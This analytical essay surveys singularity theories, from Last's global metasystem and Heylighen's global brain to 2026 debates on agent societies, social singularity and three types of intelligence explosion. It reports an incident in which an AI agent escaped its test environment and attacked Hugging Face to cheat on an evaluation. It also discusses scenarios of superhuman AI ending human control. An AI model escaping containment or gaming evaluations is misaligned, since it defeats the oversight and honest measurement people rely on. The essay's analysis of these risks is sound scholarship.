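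In his 2020 book, Last treats the formation of the global brain as the singularity itself. Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the volume that includes Last's chapter, instead places the global brain after the singularity, mentioning "the establishment of a global brain post-singularity".

### The birth of technological life

Part III of the thesis goes beyond a new form of society. Its main idea is *atechnogenesis*, a theory of the potential birth of technological life, which Last had already published in *Big Historical Foundations for Deep Future Speculations* (2017). The word echoes *abiogenesis*, the origin of life from lifeless chemicals. Last offers atechnogenesis as an addition to the theory of the technological singularity, or a reinterpretation of it.

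In the 2015 article, Last distinguishes two paths of evolution, one through biochemistry and the other through culture and technology, and says they may compete. So far, technology has depended on living things to reproduce it. Even a program that copies itself needs chips that people have made and power that people supply. A clear case of technological life would be a population of machines that mined their own materials, generated their own energy and built their own successors. Such machines would not have to be intelligent, since bacteria do the equivalent without a brain, so atechnogenesis could occur without a technological singularity. A superintelligent program that relied on human engineers to keep it running would not be alive in this sense.

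P2P Foundation's *Atechnogenesis* defines the word differently, as the passage from a world without technology to a world with it, and traces that passage back to the emergence of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago. The two meanings are compatible if the first stone tools started a process that self-reproducing machines would complete, but then the birth of technological life would be extremely long.

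Last also speculates that technological life might eventually become an "Omega Civilization", which he imagines in two versions, expansion and compression. Expansion suggests a civilisation that spreads through space, and compression suggests one that packs ever more activity into less space and time, which would continue the trend he sees in human history.

It is not obvious that people would benefit from this. According to the publisher's description of the book, humans are attempting to create an "independent domain" of evolution that gives them new levels of freedom. If the domain is really independent, the products that last will be those best at surviving, and they will support human freedom only where that helps them survive.

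### The global commons

In the nearer term, Last (2017) was concerned with who would own the machines. In *Global Commons in the Global Brain*, he expected robots and AI to disrupt work on a large scale and widen inequality by about 2020 to 2025. He took these changes as a sign that a global metasystem was emerging, and proposed a way to organise it that was neither a market nor a state.

The proposal has two parts. The *automated commons* would be the machines that run basic services such as farming, energy, transport, education and health care. Everyone would have access to them, nobody would own them, and they would gradually replace human labour where people wanted them to. The *collaborative commons* would be networks in which people offer one another skills, knowledge and goods, based on trust and reputation instead of money. In a passage reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *Global Brain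 as Mechanism for the Global Commons*, Last calls this the "commonification" of things that companies now sell.

Last prefers direct democracy and distributed control to a world government that runs the commons. In another extract from the paper, P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, he criticises people whose fear of machine learning leads them to favour a centralised "Global State" that would develop advanced technology in secret and try to stop others from developing it openly. Last (2015) had already argued for digital and democratic ways of organising a fourth metasystem in *Information-Energy Metasystem Model*.

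Last admits that the practical difficulties are serious. Some resources are scarce, the institutions need upkeep, and powerful interests would oppose the plan. To address these difficulties, he draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose 1990 book *Governing the Commons* described how communities manage shared resources without privatising them or handing them to the state.

Ostrom's work supports the proposal less than Last suggests. Her successful examples include Swiss mountain pastures and Spanish irrigation canals, where the users could watch one another and had clear rules about who was allowed in. Last wants universal access, which works for an encyclopedia because one person's reading leaves just as much for everyone else. But a litre of water or an hour on a hospital scanner can serve only one person. Ostrom did find that larger commons could work if people organised them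 in layers, with local groups inside regional ones. A global commons would probably need many such layers and someone to settle disputes between them, which might make it resemble the state Last hopes to avoid.

It is also unclear whether Last means the commons as a forecast or a political programme. He writes that people cannot prevent or control the transition, but can guide it "or not", and that if they don't, they will probably suffer. So only the technological disruption is supposed to be unavoidable. If nobody builds a global commons, he can say that people chose badly and leave his theory of evolution unchanged.

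### Would anyone know if it had happened?

Three past cases are a small basis for a theory, but they allow some checks. Last claims that a new information medium has always come before people "stabilised" a new energy source. However, farming began about 11,000 years ago and writing only a little over 5,000 years ago, so farmers managed without writing for more than half of that time. The word "stabilised" makes the claim hard to refute, because nobody can say when farming became stable. Last also names the Inca Empire as a vast agricultural state, but the Incas had no writing in the ordinary sense and kept records on knotted cords. The cords could count as a substitute, but if any system of records will do, it is hard to see how a large state could fail to fit the theory.

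Last dates the first printing in East Asia to 713 and movable type to 1041, but the industrial transition began centuries later, in England. A new medium is evidently not enough to bring about a transition, and Last's theory does not specify how long the delay should be.

The sizes of human groups do not suggest a regular pattern either. The typical upper size of a tribe is 5 times that of the largest ape groups, the largest agricultural empires were 400,000 times as large as such a tribe, and the largest nation-states are 15 times as large as those empires. A global metasystem of 8 to 12 billion people would be only five to eight times as large as the largest state. The analogy also weakens at this last step. Many tribes, kingdoms and states existed at once and competed, and the successful ones spread, but the planet has room for only one global metasystem.

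Last recognises that the Internet and solar power are not enough. A metasystem transition is by definition the formation of a new *control*, and he lists several possible forms: regulation by a body like the United Nations, closer cooperation like that in the European Union, stronger local government, or something new based on artificial and collective intelligence. He admits to having "more questions than answers". If all of these outcomes would confirm the theory, it predicts very little. But stronger local government at the expense of larger units would be the opposite of A1 + A2 + A3 = B, so it should count as a failure.

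A reasonable test of success would be whether a worldwide system could make decisions on many subjects, such as war, taxation and energy, that states had to follow even when they disliked them. The Universal Postal Union has coordinated international mail since 1874, but it covers only one subject, and hardly anyone would call it a new stage of evolution. Leaving the system should also be practically impossible for its members, as it is for the cells of an animal. The European Union does not meet this condition, since Britain left in 2020.

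Last gives a rough date by which his prediction could fail. He suggests that disruption of the nation-state and the stabilisation of something higher could characterise the first half of this century. If by 2050 nearly everyone were online and solar power were the main source of energy, but states still held final authority, the new medium and energy source would have arrived without the control they were supposed to make possible. If fossil fuels still dominated in 2050, Last could reply that the conditions for the transition had not yet been met, so the prediction could not yet be tested.

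The forecasts have a mixed record so far. Most people lacked Internet access in 2015 and more than two-thirds now have it, but fossil fuels still supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy. During the pandemic in 2020, governments closed their borders within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in state power over travel. The forecast of large-scale disruption to work by 2025 was at best early, since unemployment in most rich countries was still fairly low that year.

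Last's summary of his thesis also makes the theory harder to test. He says that Part III lets people make predictions, but that Part IV helps them avoid projecting onto a future that is "impossible to predict". He adds that the present is a historical anomaly, which limits anyone's ability to forecast. If the present is an anomaly, the three earlier transitions are a poor guide to the fourth.

Published comments on the theory have been friendly but do little to settle these questions. Heylighen praised the book for its lucid review of the main scenarios, but he had supervised the thesis. In his endorsement, he refers to a "discontinuous transition to a wholly different regime", a sharper break than a sigmoid. Harper discusses several chapters of the 2020 volume in detail but mentions Last's only in passing, as an account of something emerging from global interconnectedness.

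Another chapter in that volume, by S. Dobrolyubov, treats the transition to a global society as a singularity and, as Harper reports, dates it to the year 3930, nearly nineteen centuries after the deadline Last's article implies. Since both authors expect societies to unite, a united world would show that Last was right about the cause only if the Internet and a new source of energy had made the union possible.

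## Two proposals of 2026, a plural intelligence explosion and a social singularity

Dobrolyubov placed the singularity nineteen centuries away, while the heads of the leading AI companies tend to place it in the present. They mean different things by it in different statements.

### Public claims that the singularity has begun

In February 2025, Musk wrote that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’*, he meant that AI would soon surpass human intelligence, and he was hinting that it was almost too late to stop it. The point at which AI surpasses human intelligence is Vinge's threshold, which does not require machines that improve themselves. Klainerman, however, took Musk to be talking about self-improving machines.

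Altman's claim four months later in *The Gentle Singularity*, that humanity was already "past the event horizon", is harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. But Altman reports only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" in the essay, with people using AI to speed up AI research. He distinguishes this from a system that rewrites its own code without help.

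Much of the essay is closer to Kurzweil. Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" on which wonders soon become routine, and he expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. Vinge's opaque wall would make such forecasts impossible. Altman writes that the industry is building "a brain for the world", by which he means a personalised service that everyone can use, not a network in which the users are parts.

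The image of an event horizon suits a gentle singularity, since a traveller crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual. But the essay does not explain why a war or a ban could not still stop work on AI, and Altman himself now wants limits. In December 2026 he said that governments would have to restrict how fast and how far AI may improve itself (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). If governments can still do that, humanity has not passed the point of no return.

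In the same interview, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", though in July he had said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He has thus gone from past the horizon to inside the singularity and then back to just before it, which makes sense only if he has changed what he means by the word. In December he was thinking of models much more intelligent than people, and he wanted limits so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". His 2025 essay did not use this idea of a prediction horizon.

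*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the July remark followed an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in order to cheat on an evaluation. Musk, too, declared, "We are in the Singularity." Brian Jackson, a research director at a consulting firm, disagreed, because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had given it and OpenAI could shut it down. Jackson would want to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself, which is closer to Last's technological life than to Vinge's superhuman intelligence.

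By the usual technical standard, the singularity had not happened by the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of "the foothills of the singularity", a phrase the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus preferred. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus doubts that any single moment will ever deserve the name, because intelligence has many dimensions and AI advances faster on some than on others.

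### A society instead of a titanic mind

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers on a Google team, start from much the same premise and conclude that an intelligence explosion is "already here". They expect a society of people and AI agents, and reject the picture of the singularity as a "single, titanic mind" that improves itself until it is godlike. They also published the essay in *Science*.

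They cite Vinge and Kurzweil as sources for the view they reject, which is a little unfair. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence include people in the superhuman system, and Kurzweil's Singularity is a merger of people and machines. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have been a better example of that view.

They argue mainly from history that each earlier "intelligence explosion" produced a new social unit of thought rather than a better individual brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, not as their habitats became harder. Language then let knowledge accumulate, so that each generation did not have to rediscover it all, and writing, law and bureaucracy extended this process. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, but the system he worked in was in practice more intelligent than he was. They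 see language models, which learn from humanity's accumulated writing, as a continuation of this history.

The primate example does not fit the argument well. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whom the essay cites, found that species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Social life may have been the cause, but the result was a better individual brain. Language and writing are more convincing examples, but they may show only that cooperation was the fastest route open to humans, since evolution takes a very long time to enlarge a brain. Engineers can enlarge a model within months, so machines may not need to take the same route.

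Evans and colleagues use "explosion" to mean a major evolutionary transition, not Good's feedback loop, and they give no rate of growth. They can therefore say that the explosion has already begun without claiming that any machine is redesigning itself.

They expect the new society to consist largely of "centaurs", combinations of people and AI that form and dissolve many times a day. One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and then combine the results. Vinge's merging and splitting minds and Goertzel's mindplexes were similar ideas.

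The essay proposes *institutional alignment* to keep such a society safe. Developers now shape a model's behaviour mainly by having people rate its answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They think this cannot work for billions of agents. A courtroom depends on defined roles such as judge, attorney and jury, whoever fills them, and AI systems could take on similar roles to check one another. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments of the government's own systems.

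The comparison with a parent understates what training can do, because a company trains a model once and every copy inherits the result. But training one model cannot settle how billions of copies will behave together, which is Schneider's megasystem control problem. Institutions could help, but only if the agents in them are independent. If three independent auditors each miss 10 per cent of violations, only 0.1 per cent get past all three, but if the auditors are copies of one model with the same blind spots, 10 per cent still get through.

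### The voices inside one model

Evans and colleagues also argue that thought is social even inside a single machine. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which two of them co-wrote. The study is about reasoning models, which learn in training to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another AI model searched the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as questions with answers, changes of perspective, disagreement and reconciliation. After allowing for the problem and the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more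 likely to change perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. The judging model also divided the text among voices with different personalities, and found seven in DeepSeek-R1's attempt to rewrite one sentence. One of the seven objected to a word because it added a new idea.

To test whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers used a tool to split the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 into 32,768 features. They chose one that is active around expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and varied its strength while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles. A typical puzzle asks for 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature doubled accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

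The doubling may have little to do with conversation in general. Strengthening a random conversational feature did only about 4 percentage points better than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the feature for surprise, which also made the model check its results much more often. Suppressing that feature lowered the score by only about three points, so the model's normal performance hardly depended on it.

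The training experiments are better evidence. The researchers rewarded a small model for correct answers and correct formatting, but not for conversation. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent in 250 steps, and its output came to contain more self-questioning and self-contradiction. The researchers also prepared some models with dialogues and others with monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue models reached about 38 per cent accuracy and the monologue models 28. With a different small model, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. The models were tiny and the tasks simple, but a conversational style evidently helped the models learn.

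### Many voices and one owner

The essay describes these results as "a community conversation" inside the model. Kim and colleagues are more careful. They decline to say whether the text is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion, and their method could not settle the question. The judging model estimated the number of speakers well when they tested it on transcripts of human debates, but it would presumably also find several voices in a dialogue that Plato wrote alone.

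Two other studies give further reason for caution. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight "personas", such as a planner and a verifier, in the internal activity of four models. These signals predicted correct answers no better than randomly chosen signals, and the eight overlapped so much that they amounted to fewer than four independent dimensions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) could sometimes detect a model's decision to use a tool before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers artificially altered the decision, the text often justified the new one. Some of what reads like a debate may therefore come after the decision.

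Even separate agents do not guarantee a useful variety of opinion. In one test in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate among ten copies of a model raised accuracy on hard questions from 85 to 90 per cent but used nearly fifteen times as much text as a single copy. Overall, copies did better correcting their own work in isolation than debating without guidance. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research in which leaderless groups of agents developed shared biases.

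Even if models do reason best as a society, power would not necessarily be spread among many. All the voices in a chain of thought run on computers that one company can switch off, and OpenAI ran all 10,000 of the agents in Klainerman's account of the Navier–Stokes result. A society of agents with a single owner could even carry out Good's intelligence explosion, if thousands of copies of a model worked together on its successor.

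This weakens the essay's most practical claim, that a "monolithic singularity" framework leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". Evans and colleagues do not name any such policy. They have a point about regulators who examine one model at a time, because such regulators could miss harm that arises between models, such as collusion among automated trading platforms. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also argues that general intelligence may first emerge from a patchwork of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. But "first" leaves room for a single dominant system later. The limits on self-improvement that Altman wants would also make sense for a society of agents, since it can improve itself too. And a danger can be worth preparing for even if it never arises.

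### A global brain without the unity

Evans and colleagues never mention the global brain, although the society they describe closely resembles it. As in Heylighen's network theory, people and machines think together, and the whole can know more than any member. Goertzel once proposed a "central conscious theater", and Last hopes for a more coherent order, whereas Evans and colleagues want intelligence to grow "like a city, not a single meta-mind". They treat conflict as a resource that institutions should preserve. In Turchin's terms, the parts unite but many bodies share control over them. Sandberg could call this a phase transition, but it isn't a global-brain singularity if that means the birth of one higher-level intelligence.

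It is also unclear in both views what people will contribute. The essay describes a future with eight billion people and, eventually, trillions of agents. Two trillion agents would be 250 for every person. Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, but they do not explain why the agents would keep needing them. In Goertzel's 2015 version of the global brain, AGIs gradually took over the thinking that people had done.

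### A rupture that expectation causes

People may react to AI long before anyone has built the institutions Evans and colleagues want. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences suggests that this reaction could itself be a historical break. He was responding to forecasts of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI with little resistance. He distinguishes the *technological singularity*, a threshold in the development of AI, from the *social singularity*, a break in society that comes from expecting that threshold, whether or not anyone ever reaches it.

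He describes several mechanisms that could produce such a break:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about a situation. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound.
- **Mobilisation.** Beliefs become politically important when groups organise around them. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. His precedents include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who struck partly over AI in 2023.
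- **Lock-in.** Early decisions can be hard to reverse. An act of Parliament settled Britain's dispute over railway gauges in 1846, and choices about how to train or release AI models might last as long.
- **Divergence between countries.** The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, so AI will spread at different speeds and meet different kinds of resistance.
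- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI is taking away their freedom and will fight to get it back.

For a social singularity, the reaction must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Protests and new regulations are not enough by themselves. In the most striking case, the reaction prevents the technological singularity. Many people come to believe that superintelligence is near and dangerous, they organise, governments impose strict limits, and nobody builds it, which makes the forecast self-defeating. In another case, the warnings fail and the technological singularity follows.

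Expectations can also bring the event closer, as Last said of Kurzweil's influence on AI development. Axios reports that a company named Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Its investors presumably think this is possible. Altman's call for limits is also a response to something that has not yet happened, but it would tend to delay the event.

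Jedlička is right to separate the two events. A society could change abruptly because people expect a technology that never arrives, just as a false rumour can cause a bank run. This would be a general singularity that needed no superhuman intelligence. However, Jedlička gives no measure of how large or sudden the change must be. Expectations about AI have already redirected a great deal of money and research, so one could argue that the social singularity has begun.

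It would also be hard to prove that a reaction had prevented anything. If nobody has built superintelligence by 2060, the limits may have worked, or superintelligence may have been harder to build than people thought. Von Foerster's population forecast is a useful warning, because births fell as he had recommended, but the forecast probably did little to cause the fall.

The differences between countries make prevention less likely. If Europe banned the most advanced AI and the United States and China did not, the technological singularity could still happen in the United States or China, which was Vinge's objection to such laws in 1993. Preventing it would take a reaction in every country able to build the technology, or an agreement among them. But the same differences could help researchers, because if two countries had similar resources and only the one without limits developed superintelligence,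 that would be fairly good evidence that limits work.

### Three explosions in place of one

The technological singularity may not be a single event. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide Good's feedback loop into three by what AI improves. AI might write better software for AI, design better chips, or work with robots to build more chips. In his 2025 essay, Altman mentions the software loop when he discusses faster AI research, and the production loop when he imagines robots that build more robots and chip factories.

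Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over these jobs in that order, so each explosion in the table includes the loops of the one above it. "Effective compute" means computing power after allowing for improvements in software. The odds are rough guesses.

| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Where power would lie |
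|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a model | 50% | 10¹² times | Possibly one country or company |
| AI technology | Chip research as well | Many months to make new chips | 75% | 10¹⁸ times | The United States and allies that supply the chip industry |
| Full stack | Chip production as well | Years to build factories | 90% | 10²³ times | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

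Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, Davidson and colleagues estimate that output doubles r times for each doubling of effort, with r about 1.2 but possibly anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. If software that is twice as good does research twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, this factor is 0.89, so if the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into about nine years. With r at 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, so progress would slow and the explosion would end.

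As in the speed explosion, a fixed delay in each doubling would keep growth from reaching infinity in a finite time. With r at 1.2, the thirteenth doubling would take only three months, as long as it now takes to train a model.

The explosions could also come separately. In what Davidson and colleagues call the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly but slows after becoming about a thousand times better, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Explosions in chips and factories start later and build more slowly, but eventually become extremely fast. During the lull, observers could reasonably disagree about whether the singularity had already happened or was still to come.

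The last column of the table is a better guide to who will hold power than the number of voices in a chain of thought. A million agents debating in one company's data centres would belong in the top row, however diverse their opinions. Power would be more widely shared if progress depended on mines, power stations and chip factories in many countries, but only among their owners.

The odds in the table leave out regulation and conflict, the forces that interest Jedlička. There would probably be least time for either to stop a software explosion, which could run for months in existing buildings before most people understood what was happening. To prevent it, people would have to act on expectation alone. A full-stack explosion needs land, permits and years of construction, so opponents would have many more chances to block it. But Davidson and colleagues think that authoritarian countries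 might be able to expand their industry fastest, and public opposition would be least likely to succeed in those countries.

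## Whether a singularity is desirable under each definition

Whether people should oppose or pursue a singularity depends on which event they mean. A patient may hope that a superintelligent machine will cure her disease, a peace campaigner may hope that a better connected humanity will stop fighting wars, and an investor may hope that the economy will double every two weeks. All three could say that the singularity would be good, but any one of these hopes could come true without the other two.

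Four questions help to separate these hopes. Do humans remain part of what results? Who steers it? Can anyone stop it? Who benefits?

### Extinction, succession and merger

In his 1993 essay, Vinge is gloomy about the technological singularity. He predicts that soon after technology creates superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". He thinks physical extinction is possible but may not be the scariest outcome. Superhuman minds might use minds of about human ability to run devices or serve as components of larger minds. Vinge imagines some of these workers as so single-minded that psychiatrists of his time would have put them in a mental hospital. They might not be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to humans left.

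Vinge also doubts that anyone could steer such minds. Good hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge answers that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thinks any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He also mentions a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributes to Good, of treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge finds the idea wonderful but admits that it is hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. Inferiors may be unable to repay kind treatment, and those who offer it may have no superiors to impress.

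Since Vinge believes that nobody can prevent the Singularity if it is possible, he looks for a gentler way into it. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, because people would take part in the change. By the end of the essay, he is sure only that it deserves consideration and may provide more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals could create "a rather sinister elite". He also argues that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person.

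The best outcome Vinge can imagine is that humans become their own successors and treat those who stay unenhanced well. Even then, he thinks a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop. A mind that kept growing might eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been. Vinge concludes that the new era is too different to fit into "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate minds joined only by slow communication. This conclusion goes too far, because someone deciding today whether to fund the research has to use today's values, whatever her successors may think of them. Vinge himself uses ordinary values when he calls the possible results "pretty bad".

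Kurzweil is much more hopeful, because in his version people merge with the technology and share its gains. He writes that "we will gain power over our fates" and live as long as we want, which he distinguishes from living forever. He also expects the nonbiological part of our intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of this century. If that means a factor of 10²⁴, the biological part would be like a quarter of a teaspoon of water beside all the world's oceans. Such a small part can still matter, but only if it chooses the goals. Kurzweil's hope therefore depends on the human part continuing to choose them, and growth figures are not evidence that it would.

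### The Singularitarians

In 1991 Mark Potts, a member of the Extropian movement who wrote as Mark Plus, defined a *Singularitarian* as someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. The word later came to mean an activist who tries to bring the Singularity about. Kurzweil's definition is less demanding and covers anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Someone who concluded that the Singularity would be a catastrophe and spent their life trying to prevent it would be a Singularitarian under Kurzweil's definition but not under the activist one.

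In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky described the Singularity as a possible and beneficial secular event that its supporters should work towards. That year he co-founded the Singularity Institute, at first to make the event happen sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of building "friendly AI".

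A rough calculation shows why someone who wants the Singularity might still put safety before speed. Suppose a good outcome has a 50 per cent chance and would last a thousand years. Bringing it forward by one year adds half a year of expected benefit, while raising its chance to 51 per cent adds ten years. The calculation is less persuasive to a patient with a year to live, because most of the benefits it counts go to people not yet born, and she would get none of them if a cure came too late.

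The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was a religious rather than a scientific vision, and that engineers should help with problems such as poverty and climate change instead. Kurzweil has rejected such criticism, citing decades of data on the exponential growth of computing. These data may help predict when machines will be powerful, but they are not evidence that people will welcome the result.

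### Heylighen's return to Eden

Heylighen has defended the global brain as something to hope for since at least *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002), where he complained that utopias had gone out of fashion, replaced by pessimism and apathy. In the later abstract of *The Global Brain*, he called his scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and a counterweight to gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots.

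Heylighen (2013) gives his fullest version of this hope, a paradise run by a superhuman intelligence, in *Return to Eden?*. He argues that this intelligence will be spread across all people and their devices, and will be so capable that the traditional attributes of God describe it best, though he gives each attribute a "pragmatic" meaning. Heylighen (2015), in *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*, announced that the paper had been published as a chapter in the volume that Goertzel co-edited. The chapter before it is *How Will the Artilect War Start?* by Hugo de Garis, who expects people to fight over whether to build godlike machines at all.

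The table gives Heylighen's four attributes, together with the developments that HuffPost (2014) listed in an enthusiastic summary of his paper.

| Attribute | Practical meaning | What is supposed to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Knowing everything needed to solve people's problems | AI, online courses, a Web whose data computers can interpret |
| Omnipresence | Being available anywhere at any time | Wearable computers, cloud computing, connected objects |
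| Omnipotence | Providing any product or service at negligible cost | Robots, 3D printing, connected objects |
| Omnibenevolence | Aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number | Education, abundance, better connections between people |

Heylighen expected these abilities within a few decades. People would then live in abundance and peace, and the global brain would help them develop their talents and create new knowledge.

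Better technology can plausibly bring a network closer to omniscience, omnipresence and omnipotence, which are abilities. Benevolence concerns a network's aims, which need not improve as it becomes more capable. HuffPost admits that this attribute is "the hardest to justify". The argument for it is that people have tended to become less violent as they became richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures. This trend is encouraging, but it has terrible exceptions, such as Germany, which in 1933 was one of the best educated countries in the world.

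The aim also needs care, because "the greatest number" does not include everyone. Suppose one policy gives 99 people two units of happiness each and takes a hundred from one person, while another gives all hundred people 0.9 units each. The totals are 98 and 90, so a system that maximised total happiness would choose the first policy, which ruins one person's life.

Heylighen acknowledges dangers on the way, including failures that spread through an overconnected world, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through a passive way of life, and a conservative backlash against rapid change. He thinks that nobody can predict the exact effects, but that precautions such as a "global immune system" could prevent the worst of them. As the commentator in *Dialogue 11.1* objected, none of this makes the benevolent network likely. The immune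 system also raises a problem, because attacking psychological parasites would require it to distinguish delusions from unpopular opinions.

### Does a superorganism swallow its members?

Critics often object more generally that the idea of society as an organism is a disguised argument for totalitarian rule. Cells exist for the sake of the body, and a government that saw its citizens the same way could justify almost anything. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen acknowledges that the comparison reminds people of Hitler, Stalin and Orwell's novels, and gives several replies.

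Heylighen argues that totalitarian states did not work like organisms, a point he takes from Turchin, a cyberneticist and Soviet dissident. A living thing constantly adjusts to feedback, whereas Soviet planners issued orders and took little notice of the results, so they could not find out how many shoes people needed. This explains well why the Soviet economy failed. But it is less reassuring now, because a government with cameras, payment records and AI to analyse them would have plenty of feedback, and could avoid the planners' mistakes while still imprisoning its critics.

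Heylighen also argues that integration mainly restricts the powerful. As organisations come to depend on each other, each finds it harder to dominate the rest, and he suggests that this is why the United States distrusts the United Nations. However, mutual dependence can be very unequal. A small shop and the search engine that sends it customers depend on each other, but only the shop would go bankrupt if the relationship ended.

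A related fear is of a hive in which everybody thinks alike, like the Borg, a race of linked cyborgs in Star Trek. Heylighen replies that such a society would be inefficient. He cites the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that a system needs a variety of responses to cope with a variety of disturbances. For example, if there are twelve possible disturbances, the system has three responses, and no response has the same result for two disturbances, then the system cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below four. So to survive, a superorganism should encourage its members to be different and to make their own decisions. Even an ant colony finds more food if some ants wander off the established trails.

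Ashby's law is a good argument against uniformity, but it does not show that a system's members would be free. It requires varied responses, and a system can get those from specialists who did not choose their specialty. The human body contains hundreds of types of cell, and those that start to multiply without control are cancer cells. In the same paper, Heylighen lists cancer cells among the renegades that an immune system removes, and names the police, the courts and the army as society's equivalent of that system.

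The ability to leave protects people better than variety does. Heylighen sees no reason why a superorganism should not tolerate harmless hermits and communes, but he expects few people to choose that life, because society provides so much comfort, company and medical care. He compares the superorganism's rules to traffic laws, under which drivers give up the freedom to choose their side of the road and in return can travel almost anywhere. The comparison works for rules that are arbitrary and benefit everyone about equally, but not for a rule about who may publish what, because the content of such a rule matters far more than everyone following the same one.

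Heylighen also expects the benefits to spread to poor countries, since the Internet costs less to install than roads or running water and speech technology would let illiterate people use it. Most people are now online, so he was largely right about access, but much of the profit goes to the companies that own the services.

He thinks that probably only a major catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, could stop the process. HuffPost says more simply that "evolution can't be stopped". But evolution does not have to take any particular direction. Sponges, to which Heylighen compares human society, have remained loosely organised for more than 500 million years.

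### Žižek on shared minds

The philosopher Slavoj Žižek sees the danger in the unity that some enthusiasts want. His book *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020) is about machines that would connect one brain directly to another. According to Philosophy Portal's summary, such a link would let minds connect without language, which would amount to a collective immersion in "Singularity". Žižek compares this hope to that of the Soviet "bio-cosmists", who wanted science to achieve the goals of religion, including immortality and the resurrection of the dead.

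Žižek's objection depends on a reading of the story of Eden that is almost the opposite of Heylighen's. In Heylighen's paper, Eden is the state of peace and plenty to which technology will return us. Žižek thinks the Fall made people human, because desire comes from lacking something, and a technology that ended the lack would take away the reason for wanting anything.

People who shared feelings directly might lose some of what conversation gives them. A woman explaining her grief to a friend has to search for words, and may discover what she feels only by finding them. She can also keep some of it to herself. If the friend received the grief directly, she would neither search for words nor choose what to share. Vinge found this prospect attractive as well as frightening, since he imagined a time when "we can truly know one another".

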